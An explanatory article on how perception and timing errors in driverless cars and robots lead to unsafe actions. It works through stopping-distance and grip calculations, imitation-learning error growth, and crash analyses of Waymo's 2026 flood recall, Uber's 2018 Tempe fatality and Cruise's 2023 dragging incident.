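# When robots and vehicles misjudge the physical world: how perception errors become unsafe actions

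## What does it mean for a machine to act on a wrong picture of the physical world?

A self-driving car or a robot chooses its movements from an estimate of its surroundings. Software uses sensor readings to estimate such things as where the road runs, how far away the nearest person is, and what a cup might weigh. But the result of each movement depends on the actual road and the actual cup. If the estimate is wrong in a way that matters for the next movement, the machine may attempt something impossible or do something dangerous. Roboticists, vehicle engineers and control theorists (who study how to steer a system by feedback) have all worked on this problem, often under different names.

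On 20 April 2026, a car operated by the driverless taxi company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. The car's software detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove into it. Floodwater carried the car into Salado Creek, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported. The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt.

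Waymo described the event to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in the recall filing *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to Waymo, the defect is that on faster roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems (ADSs), meaning the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, under stated conditions, without a human driver. The filing describes the car's behavior but not the reason for it, because Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

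Slowing down is a sensible response to some water, but a car that stopped for every puddle would also be a hazard. Waymo has told Motor1, a car magazine, that it designed its system to tell puddles from flooded roads. It is hard to tell which kind of water lies ahead, and to decide what the car should do while that is uncertain.

The interim remedy did not change that judgement. On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they may operate. The restriction works only if somebody knows in advance where the water will be. On 20 May, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, according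 to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no forecast covers.

NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to describe a final remedy in an amended filing, but no such filing appears to have become public. In September, CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that rides had resumed there after Waymo updated its software for flood detection, navigation and weather alerts. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in the city could hail a car by 14 October. It is unclear whether the company regards those updates as the final remedy. Campbell's *Waymo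 pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that, even after the updates, several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo paused its service in the city.

### The loop from sensing to control

Engineers commonly describe such a machine as a loop. Sensing collects raw readings, such as camera images, distances from a laser scanner or, in a robot arm, joint angles and the force at the wrist. Estimating turns those readings into a description of the scene, for instance a lane with water across it forty metres ahead. Predicting uses that description to forecast how other road users will move and what would happen to the machine itself under each movement it could make. The planner chooses a route, a movement or a sequence of steps, and the controller turns that choice into steering,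 braking or motor commands. The machine moves, the sensors pick up a slightly different scene, and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

In San Antonio, the system detected the water, so its sensing and at least part of its estimation worked. The failure came somewhere between detection and braking, where the system treated "potentially untraversable" water as a reason to slow but not to stop.

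The loop between perception and action also matters for testing. Open-loop testing scores a system's outputs on recorded data, where a bad decision doesn't change the next frame. Closed-loop testing, in a simulator or on a track, lets each action change what the machine encounters next. A planner that slows for floodwater but doesn't stop may score well in an open-loop test, and only a closed-loop test would show the car entering the water.

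Perception, decision and movement need not be separate pieces of software. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Shandong University, traces how they came to be combined. Robots of the 1980s and 1990s kept them in distinct modules and followed hand-written rules. Machine learning first entered inside single modules, such as the one that recognises objects. From the 2010s, researchers began to train policies that map sensor input directly to action. The current form is the vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a single AI model that turns camera images and an instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") directly into robot movements. RT-2 and OpenVLA are examples. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images and text but answers in text, so a robot that uses one as its planner still needs another component to move its arm.

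Errors can be hard to spot in both designs, for different reasons. With separate modules, an engineer can read what passed between them, which is presumably how Waymo could report that its car had detected the water before driving on. But Ma and colleagues observe that modules rarely pass on their uncertainty, so a planner may receive "object at 1.2 metres" with no indication that the figure is a guess. A VLA policy has no such hand-over between modules, so there is no log entry that reads "flooded lane", and an engineer would have to probe the model's internal numbers to find out whether it had detected the water. According to the survey, many VLA systems also lack any explicit check that the scene, the instruction and the movement agree.

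Designers can add safeguards at several points in the loop between perception and action. A safety filter is a separate layer that changes or blocks a proposed action if it would break a safety condition, such as a minimum distance from a person. To set that distance, the designer needs to know how wrong the system's position estimate might be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a system's past errors to calculate an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, say 95%. The basic guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the old ones, and it can fail when a scene is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. For such scenes, some operators rely on remote assistance, in which people elsewhere answer queries sent by the vehicle or suggest a path without driving it directly.

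### Three forms of the gap

A perception-to-action gap, also called perception-to-action misalignment, is a mismatch between what a machine takes the physical situation to be and what its action actually requires or causes. A little notation from control theory helps to show where the mismatch can enter. Write

s′ = f(s, a)

where s is the physical state of the world now, a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows. The machine has access to neither s nor f. It has an estimate of the state, ŝ, and some model of consequences, f̂, which may be a set of equations or may be implicit in a trained network. It picks an action for which f̂(ŝ, a) looks acceptable, and then the world delivers f(s, a). So ŝ can be wrong, or f̂ can be wrong, or the body may be unable to perform a at all.

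A machine can act unsafely because its estimate of its surroundings is wrong. In a later filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave "failing to recognize the construction zone" as one reason why its cars might enter freeway roadworks at speed. If the car's picture of the road contains no roadworks, even a perfect planner will drive into them. Robot arms have similar trouble in clutter. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, found that robots told to pick up a named object locate it much less accurately once something partly hides it. A small error in locating the object can be enough to trigger the wrong plan.

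A machine can also estimate correctly but misjudge what the estimate means physically. In this case it lacks knowledge of an affordance, the roboticists' term for what an object or place allows a particular body to do with it. A high-wheeled truck can drive through a flooded lane that a taxi perhaps cannot. The San Antonio accident fits best here, because the system detected the water and the car drove in anyway. But the public filing does not give the depth, so the accident could instead be a wrong estimate, for example if the software had put the water at ten centimetres when it was really a metre deep. Robots can make a similar mistake with an object near the edge of a table. A camera may locate both object and edge to the millimetre, yet an arrangement that looks stable in an image can tip over at a light touch, and a robot told to push the object to the edge needs to predict that.

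Finally, a machine may have a sound plan that its body cannot carry out. An action is physically feasible if the machine can perform it in its current situation, given its reach and force and the friction, clearance and time available. A car may correctly locate a stopped lorry and decide to brake, but still hit it because an icy road gives the tyres too little grip to stop in the distance left.

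For a robot, Ma and colleagues offer the instruction to "quickly grasp a fragile glass", and some simple mechanics shows why it can be impossible. Two fingers that each press on a glass with force N can hold it up with a friction force of at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Lifting a glass of mass m with upward acceleration a takes a force of m(g + a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The glass therefore stays in the grip only if

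m(g + a) ≤ 2μN

and N cannot exceed the force that cracks it. Suppose the glass weighs 300 grams, μ is 0.4 and the glass cracks at 5 newtons. The most friction available is then 4 newtons, of which the weight alone uses about 2.9. What remains allows an upward acceleration of roughly 3.5 metres per second squared. If the planner translates "quickly" into 5, the robot will either drop the glass or break it, however well it understood the request.

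These forms can overlap. A planner that assumes dry tarmac on an icy road has both a wrong estimate of friction and an infeasible plan, and a car that drives into deep water because of a misjudgement may soon lose tyre grip and be unable to carry out any plan. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because they need different fixes. A better camera might have detected the roadworks, but it would not help a system that already detects the water and drives on, nor would it help with the glass.

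### Wrong goals and broken parts

Other faults can look the same to a bystander. A machine might drive into a flood because it has the wrong goal. In that case its software accurately predicts the loss of the car but proceeds because the scoring rule gives more weight to arriving on time. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the machine would do with a perfect description of the scene and perfect physics. If it would still drive in, the goal is at fault, and if it would stop, the fault is in the perception-to-action gap. Nobody outside Waymo can run that test on the San Antonio car, though nothing in the filing suggests that the software predicted that the car would end up in the creek. The roadworks recall is harder to classify, because Waymo's other stated reason was "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, which is at least partly a matter of how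 the software weighed one danger against another.

Replacing a broken part, such as a dead camera or a leaking brake line, fixes the one vehicle it affects. But Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled systems had the flooding defect, so a new, identical car could have done the same thing. Safety standards use the term "functional insufficiency" for a design that works as built but falls short of what the situation requires. Attackers can also cause perception errors on purpose, but the flood and glass errors can happen without an attacker.

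### Unsettled names, and four claims

Researchers have not agreed on terms for these failures. Some who study VLA policies use "intention-action gap" for cases where a robot moves toward the right object but then mishandles it. In their survey, Ma and colleagues use "semantic-physical mismatch" for a decision that fits the instruction but breaks a physical constraint, and "action-consequence decoupling" for the difference between what a machine has checked against its internal model and what happens when it moves. These labels overlap. For example, the survey lists perception error among the causes of both mismatch and decoupling.

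The survey's main argument is that many failures of robots and vehicles cannot be explained by either the weaknesses of language models or the classic faults of computer-controlled machinery. The argument rests on four claims, some stronger than others.

A decision can be correct in meaning and still physically unsafe, as in the example of the glass. The survey plausibly attributes this to the text language models learn from, which rarely records where a hand made contact, which way it pushed, or how slippery the surface was.

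The same action can also have very different results in different physical states. Control theory expresses this as s′ = f(s, a), where the next state depends on both the current state and the action, but it is easy to forget when an action has a name like "pull over". One passenger told AJC that her Waymo in Atlanta first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action once, before execution, is "fundamentally insufficient", which seems too strong. A check that covers every state within a known margin of error can be enough for a short movement, and their survey cites control methods that preserve safety as long as such margins are correct.

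According to the survey, small errors grow as they pass around the loop from perception to decision to action. This can happen, particularly when a machine commits to a fast movement based on a doubtful estimate when it could have slowed down and looked again. But feedback also lets machines correct their errors. An arm that misjudges the distance to a cup by two centimetres from across the room may have it right by the time it arrives. Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on the particular loop, including its delays and how much room is left when the better reading comes in.

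The remaining claim is that steps that are each safe, or layers that each pass their own checks, can combine into something unsafe. The survey's example is a robot that tightens the bolts of an assembly in a seemingly valid order but produces a weak joint, because tightening each bolt shifts the stress on the others in a way the plan did not model. Engineers have tried to handle this with safety contracts, which specify what each layer of the system must guarantee to the next, with monitors watching for violations. Ma and colleagues judge that these contracts help, but that their value depends on how well they are written, and that they still work poorly where the surroundings change quickly.

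## How does a small error in perception become a dangerous movement?

A car is travelling at 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second, toward a van that has broken down in its lane. The car needs half a second to process what its sensors pick up and to apply the brakes. After that it loses 7 metres per second of speed every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance, as Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write it, is

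d = vL + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, L the delay and a the deceleration. Before the brakes take hold, the car covers vL, here 9.0 metres. Braking then lasts v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a), or 22.9 metres. So the car needs about 32 metres.

Suppose the planner applies full braking only when the estimated distance to the van falls to 32 metres. A well-designed planner would leave a margin, but omitting it makes the effect of each kind of error easier to see.

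### An obstacle nearer than estimated

Now let the van stand at 27 metres when the estimate puts it at 32. Once the brakes have taken hold, the car's speed after x metres follows from

v_x² = v² − 2ax

and the plan brings that speed to zero at the van's estimated position. If the van is really e metres short of that position, the car hits it at

v_hit = √(2ae)

For an error of 5 metres, the impact speed is 8.4 metres per second, or 19 miles per hour. Even a 1-metre error leads to an impact at 3.7 metres per second, because a braking car loses a lot of its speed in the last metre.

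A 5-metre error in distance can start with a much smaller mistake. A single camera does not measure distance directly, so software may infer it from how large an object looks. If the software assumes the van is 2 metres wide when it is 1.7, it will estimate that the van is 32 metres away when it is 27.

### Delay

The stopping distance already includes half a second of delay, and a planner that accounts for this delay brakes 9 metres earlier. The danger comes from delay that the planner does not account for. An extra 0.28 seconds carries the car another 5 metres, with the same result as the misjudged distance. Half a second may also be optimistic. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites older figures for automated cars from Google and Mercedes-Benz in California, with average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds. At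 0.9 seconds, the example car would need 39 metres to stop.

Part of the delay is computing time, which the usual accuracy scores leave out. They compare a vision model's output with the image it processed, however long that took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) criticizes this approach because the scene has changed by the time the model finishes. Its "streaming perception" test supplies video at 30 frames per second and, at every frame, compares the model's latest finished output with where the road users are at that moment.

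An accurate detector that took 700 milliseconds per image scored 38.0 out of 100 on the usual measure but only 6.2 on the streaming one, because its boxes showed where objects had been 21 frames earlier. A detector fast enough to keep up with the camera scored 6.0 on the streaming measure because it missed too many objects. The best detector on its own took 57 milliseconds per image and scored 12.0.

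Li and colleagues then used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, to estimate each object's velocity and predict where its box should be at the present moment. Together with better scheduling, this raised the score to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of processors raised it only to 20.3, so more than half of the lost accuracy was still not recovered. The detectors and graphics card are now old, and the scores mean little for a current car. But the mismatch between the model's output and the current scene remains for any model that takes longer to run than the scene takes to change.

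The scheduling sometimes left the detector idle so that its answers would be less out of date. Frames arrive every 33 milliseconds, and the detector takes 57 milliseconds to process one. When it finishes its first image, the newest frame is already 24 milliseconds old, so starting on that frame would produce an answer about 80 milliseconds out of date. If the detector waits 10 milliseconds for the next frame, its answer will be 57 milliseconds out of date.

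Delay also limits how fast a machine can safely go. If its sensors reliably pick up obstacles only within a range R, solving the stopping formula for speed gives

v_max = √(a²L² + 2aR) − aL

With R at 32 metres, this gives the original 40 miles per hour, and with R at 20 metres it gives 30. Drone researchers calculate similar limits. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), which tested drones dodging a pole at a range of speeds, adds the time a drone needs to tilt before it can dodge. For moving obstacles, *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) also counts the time the tracking software takes to determine that the drone must react. If the van were rolling toward the car at 5 metres per second, it would cover another 15 metres during the three-second stop. Rules on how far an industrial robot must stay from a person add up similar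 terms.

Robots that run on VLA policies can also be slow to react. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) notes that even a version of OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed took 321 milliseconds to respond on a data-centre chip. Such policies usually produce a "chunk", a short sequence of movements. Many robots stand still while the model computes a chunk, then carry out all of it without checking the camera again. If somebody moves the cup just after the camera takes its picture, the robot will keep reaching for the old place until the chunk ends.

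A robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one, but then it will have moved by the time the new chunk is ready. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the queued movements to the robot's present position. A gripper at 10 centimetres with two queued movements of 1 centimetre each will be at 12 when the new chunk starts, so the model plans from 12. This cut reaction time by a factor of up to 11.8 compared with stopping to compute, and the robot could play table-tennis rallies with a person. The method predicts only the robot's own position, though, so the model still works from a slightly old picture of the ball.

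### A road with less grip than assumed

Suppose now that the van is exactly where the estimate puts it and nothing is late, but the road is wet and allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared. The planner assumed 7. The car still has 22.9 metres in which to brake, and it hits the van at

v_hit = v√(1 − a_real/a_assumed)

which is 11.7 metres per second, or 26 miles per hour. This is a harder impact than the 5-metre error caused, although every position was right. It also grows with speed: with this mistake about friction the car always arrives at 65% of the speed at which it began to brake.

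The greatest possible deceleration on a level road is roughly μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so the two figures correspond to a μ of about 0.7 and 0.4. Vassilev and colleagues give 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. In their example, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time stops in 25.84 metres on a dry road and 50.72 metres on a wet one. The car covers 13.4 metres during the reaction time in both cases, but its braking distance triples on the wet road.

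A camera can detect the shine of a wet road, but grip also depends on the tyres, the temperature and what lies on the surface. The most direct way for a car to measure grip is to brake hard, which in the example happens too late. Robot arms have a similar problem with weight. An arm that swings a full box as if it were empty may overshoot its intended stopping point.

### An object that the system keeps losing

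To predict where an object is going, a vehicle has to recognise it as the same object from one frame to the next. Tracking software therefore links each new detection to an existing track and uses the track's history to estimate velocity. If the link breaks because the object briefly goes undetected or the software reclassifies it, the software may lose that history.

Small errors in position can produce large errors in estimated velocity. If each position reading is randomly off by about 0.3 metres, two readings a tenth of a second apart give a velocity that is typically off by 4.2 metres per second, which is too inaccurate to show whether somebody is about to step into the lane. Taking the readings a full second apart reduces the error to 0.4 metres per second. A system that starts a new track therefore needs time before it can make a useful prediction. Designers often also make it wait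 for several detections, because a car that braked for every brief detection would often brake unnecessarily.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect in highway driving. When the perception system lost the vehicle in front for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as newly detected when it reappeared. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. In the example, the car would travel 10.7 metres during a 0.6-second delay and hit the van at 12.3 metres per second. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, partly because its software kept reclassifying her and discarded her history each time.

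### Errors that accumulate

Some errors are harmless at first but build up over time. If the car's heading is off by one degree, the car drifts sideways at about 0.3 metres per second. With 75 centimetres to spare on each side, it will leave its lane after 2.4 seconds unless something corrects it.

Machines that learn by copying people have particular difficulty correcting their errors. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task and a model learns to predict the person's action from what the sensors recorded at that moment. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car near the edge. If the model's mistakes take the car there, the model has had little training on what to do, so it makes more mistakes and the car drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that total error can therefore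 grow with the square of the task's length.

Informally, the argument goes like this. A task has T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that the demonstrator would also have been in. Assume the worst, which is that after its first mistake the model never recovers and gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε, and a mistake on step t spoils that step and all T − t after it. Adding these up gives

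expected errors ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

and this grows as T². The published bound is the slightly looser T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, about one run in ten will contain a mistake over 100 steps, perhaps ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second. If every step after a mistake also goes wrong, such a run has around 50 bad steps on average. The expected total is then about 5 errors per run, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected total from 5 to about 19.

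The derivation assumes that each step adds at most one error and that the model learns only from the demonstrations. It also assumes that the model never recovers from an error, which is too pessimistic for most driving, where a drift of two centimetres usually does no harm. T² is therefore an upper limit that some tasks reach, but it would be a poor estimate for an ordinary task.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The model first learns from demonstrations as before. Then it drives, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it got into. The model trains again on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data include examples of being at the edge of the lane and steering back.

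With DAgger, the bound on extra errors becomes uTε plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the model itself gets into, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover from a mistake within five steps, uTε in the example is 5 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.5, compared with 10 under the old bound. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

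Ross and colleagues tried this in a video game, with a kart on a floating track it could fall off. More laps by a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the model that learned from demonstrations alone often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so no demonstration showed how to get away from one. The method is harder to use on a real road because it requires letting a half-trained model drive.

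Corrective examples help current robots too. *CARE* (2026) used them to train a two-armed robot for four long tasks, with 100 trials of each. Average success rose from 30.8% to 50.0% for one VLA policy, π0, and from 18.8% to 31.3% for another, π0-FAST. At least half of each policy's attempts still failed.

Foster, Block and Misra later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), that errors need only grow in proportion to the length of the task, T, even without corrections, if training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the model applies one rule throughout and could in principle match the expert exactly. In their tests with a simulated walking robot, the imitation did not get worse as tasks got longer.

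A steering angle can take any value, so a robot that learns by copying an expert's steering will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, at least for smooth policies that choose each action from the current state. This can happen even in a system that would recover by itself from a small disturbance. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. The proof shows that such systems exist, but not how many real robots are among them.

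### When a second look helps

Feedback shrinks an error only if each pass around the loop leaves less of it than before. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by 0.9, and a new error of 1 millimetre is added every time, the total deviation grows until it levels off at 10 millimetres. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, a single error of 1 millimetre grows to 117 millimetres after fifty steps.

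Looking more often can make λ larger, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. A slightly wrong policy that reacts to every small deviation may keep pushing the machine further off. Carrying out longer chunks of actions prevents this if the machine is stable without the policy's feedback, as an arm can be when its motors hold each commanded position. For less stable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend disturbing the expert during demonstrations, so that the data include recoveries. During a long chunk, however, the robot misses whatever changes around it. *React When You Need To* (2026) therefore proposes varying the interval between updates, with frequent updates only when the scene has changed.

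Old information can also turn a correction into a new error. A car that is left of centre steers right, but if its reading is out of date, it will still be steering right after it has crossed the centre. In the simplest model, the car removes its deviation x at a rate k, using a reading that is L seconds old:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − L)

The swings die out only if kL is less than π/2. With a delay L of half a second, any k above about 3.1 per second makes them grow.

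Weng and Yun found a sharp limit of this kind when they added delay to a camera-driven car in a simulator. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8% and collided in at least 83% of runs. The threshold of about 150 milliseconds may not apply to other cars, because they made only twelve runs per setting and the car also made decisions less often in the slower settings.

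When the loop is stable, a second reading can correct the error if it is more accurate than the first and the machine can still act on it. Suppose the example car had begun to brake earlier and more gently, at 4 metres per second squared on a dry road, when it estimated the van was 49 metres away but the true distance was 44. One second after the brakes take hold, the sensors measure the true distance, and half a second later the correction reaches the brakes. The car is then travelling at 11.9 metres per second with 12.7 metres left. It must slow at 5.6 metres per second squared to avoid the van, and the dry road allows braking at up to 7, so it stops in time.

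The same reading would not have helped a car that was already braking at 7 m/s². On the wet road, the car would detect almost at once that it was slowing at only 4 m/s², but it would be 17 metres short of the distance it needed to stop. It could not brake any harder, and swerving also needs grip. Taking more readings doesn't help either when they all contain the same error, as happens when a camera's bracket has bent. Engineers can design controllers to stay safe for any error up to a stated size, which means keeping some braking or distance in reserve.

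A robot has even less time to react once it touches something. The glass in the earlier example cracks at 5 newtons. If the glass and the robot's fingers together give by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons, fingers closing at 5 centimetres per second will reach that force within 10 milliseconds of touching the glass. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) reports main experiments with a delay of about 267 milliseconds. The glass would break before a policy with that delay could respond to a new camera image, though a fast force sensor or soft fingertips might still save it.

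## Why have driverless cars misjudged hazards that their sensors picked up?

In the best-documented failures of driverless cars, the sensors usually picked up the hazard in time, and the mistake came between detection and braking. Crash investigations and recall filings show roughly where in that process the mistake occurred, although much of their detail comes from the companies themselves.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing category

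On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, at about 45 miles per hour, and a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, used data from Uber to report the software's output almost second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

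The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from nearly 110 metres away. With the half-second delay and hard braking of the earlier example, a car at that speed needs about 38 metres to stop, so the radar detected her more than early enough.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, got the goal of continuing along that lane. An unidentified object, which the software labelled "other", got no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing from her speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions.

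| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
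| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking from left to right, toward the car's lane. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered almost 8 metres, or about two lane widths, between the first detection and the impact. Software that extrapolated from about a second of that movement would have predicted that she would end up in front of the car. But the software needed at least two positions to estimate her velocity, and it was left with only one each time it changed her category.

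The main failure was therefore in prediction. The software also misclassified her, but that would have mattered less if it had kept her tracking history. When it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away and had more than enough room to stop.

The planner also failed. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, it planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, but she was walking in that direction. Three tenths of a second later, that path was no longer open, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's software allowed. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and increases in deceleration to 5 metres per second squared each second.

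Uber had programmed the car to hold back from braking for one second in such an emergency, a delay called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. If a crash was unavoidable within the braking limits once the second had passed, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

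If the car had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared as soon as the emergency began, rather than waiting one second, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 miles per hour instead of 39. But that assumes the brakes could reach full force instantly. Under Uber's limit on how quickly deceleration could rise, the impact speed would have been about 35 miles per hour. Removing the wait without changing the other limits would therefore have helped only a little, and the better opportunity to act was in the few seconds before it.

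The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

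The NTSB said that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works) also contributed to the crash. It also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In a separate finding, it said Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the failure to classify the woman and predict her path. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

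Uber expected its test software to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them, but the operator was distracted when the software failed to stop the car. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also brought back the second operator and let the Volvo's own braking system work alongside Uber's software.

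### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise commissioned a report from a law firm and a technical analysis from engineers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the car's design than the law firm was.

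The pedestrian had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there at 21.7 miles per hour and later fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later.

The driverless car's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. It had all the position data it needed, but did not infer that a crash in the next lane could put a person in the car's own lane.

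The car also had room to act on that inference. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 miles per hour, about 23 metres from the point where it would hit her. With the same half-second delay and hard braking as before, it would have needed about 8 metres to stop. Instead it held its speed for another second and then accelerated gently. About two seconds before it hit her, it stopped tracking her, and from then on it recognised her only intermittently.

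The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 metres ahead. According to the engineers' analysis, the car would have avoided her if it had started to brake at that moment. It sent its braking command about half a second later and had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an event. The engineers wrote that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved, and Koopman agrees. The Nissan driver started the sequence, but a driverless car needs some way to respond to what bad drivers do.

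After the impact, the car made a different kind of error. Its front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. Its collision-detection software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, moving out of traffic is often sensible, since a stationary car in a live lane can cause another crash. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop, although the definition doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as it could be. The car set off toward the kerb a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

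The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It pulled over because its software had wrongly estimated where she was. The collision software relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when she was so close that the car's body blocked much of the laser scanner's view of her. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software only briefly detected her legs and neither classified nor tracked them.

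The car also had a mechanical signal of her presence. Her body resisted the car's movement and the left front wheel began to spin, but the software treated this as a loss of traction. It put the car into a degraded mode, which slowed it to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. This was closer to luck than to a working safeguard, because the car had not recognised that a person was there. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

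A better sensor under the car might have prevented the dragging, but the car could have avoided it even without one. Its records showed that a pedestrian had been directly in front of it and that its track of her had ended around the time of a collision. When it then detected no pedestrian, it should have concluded that it didn't know where she was and stayed in place. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. Those staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

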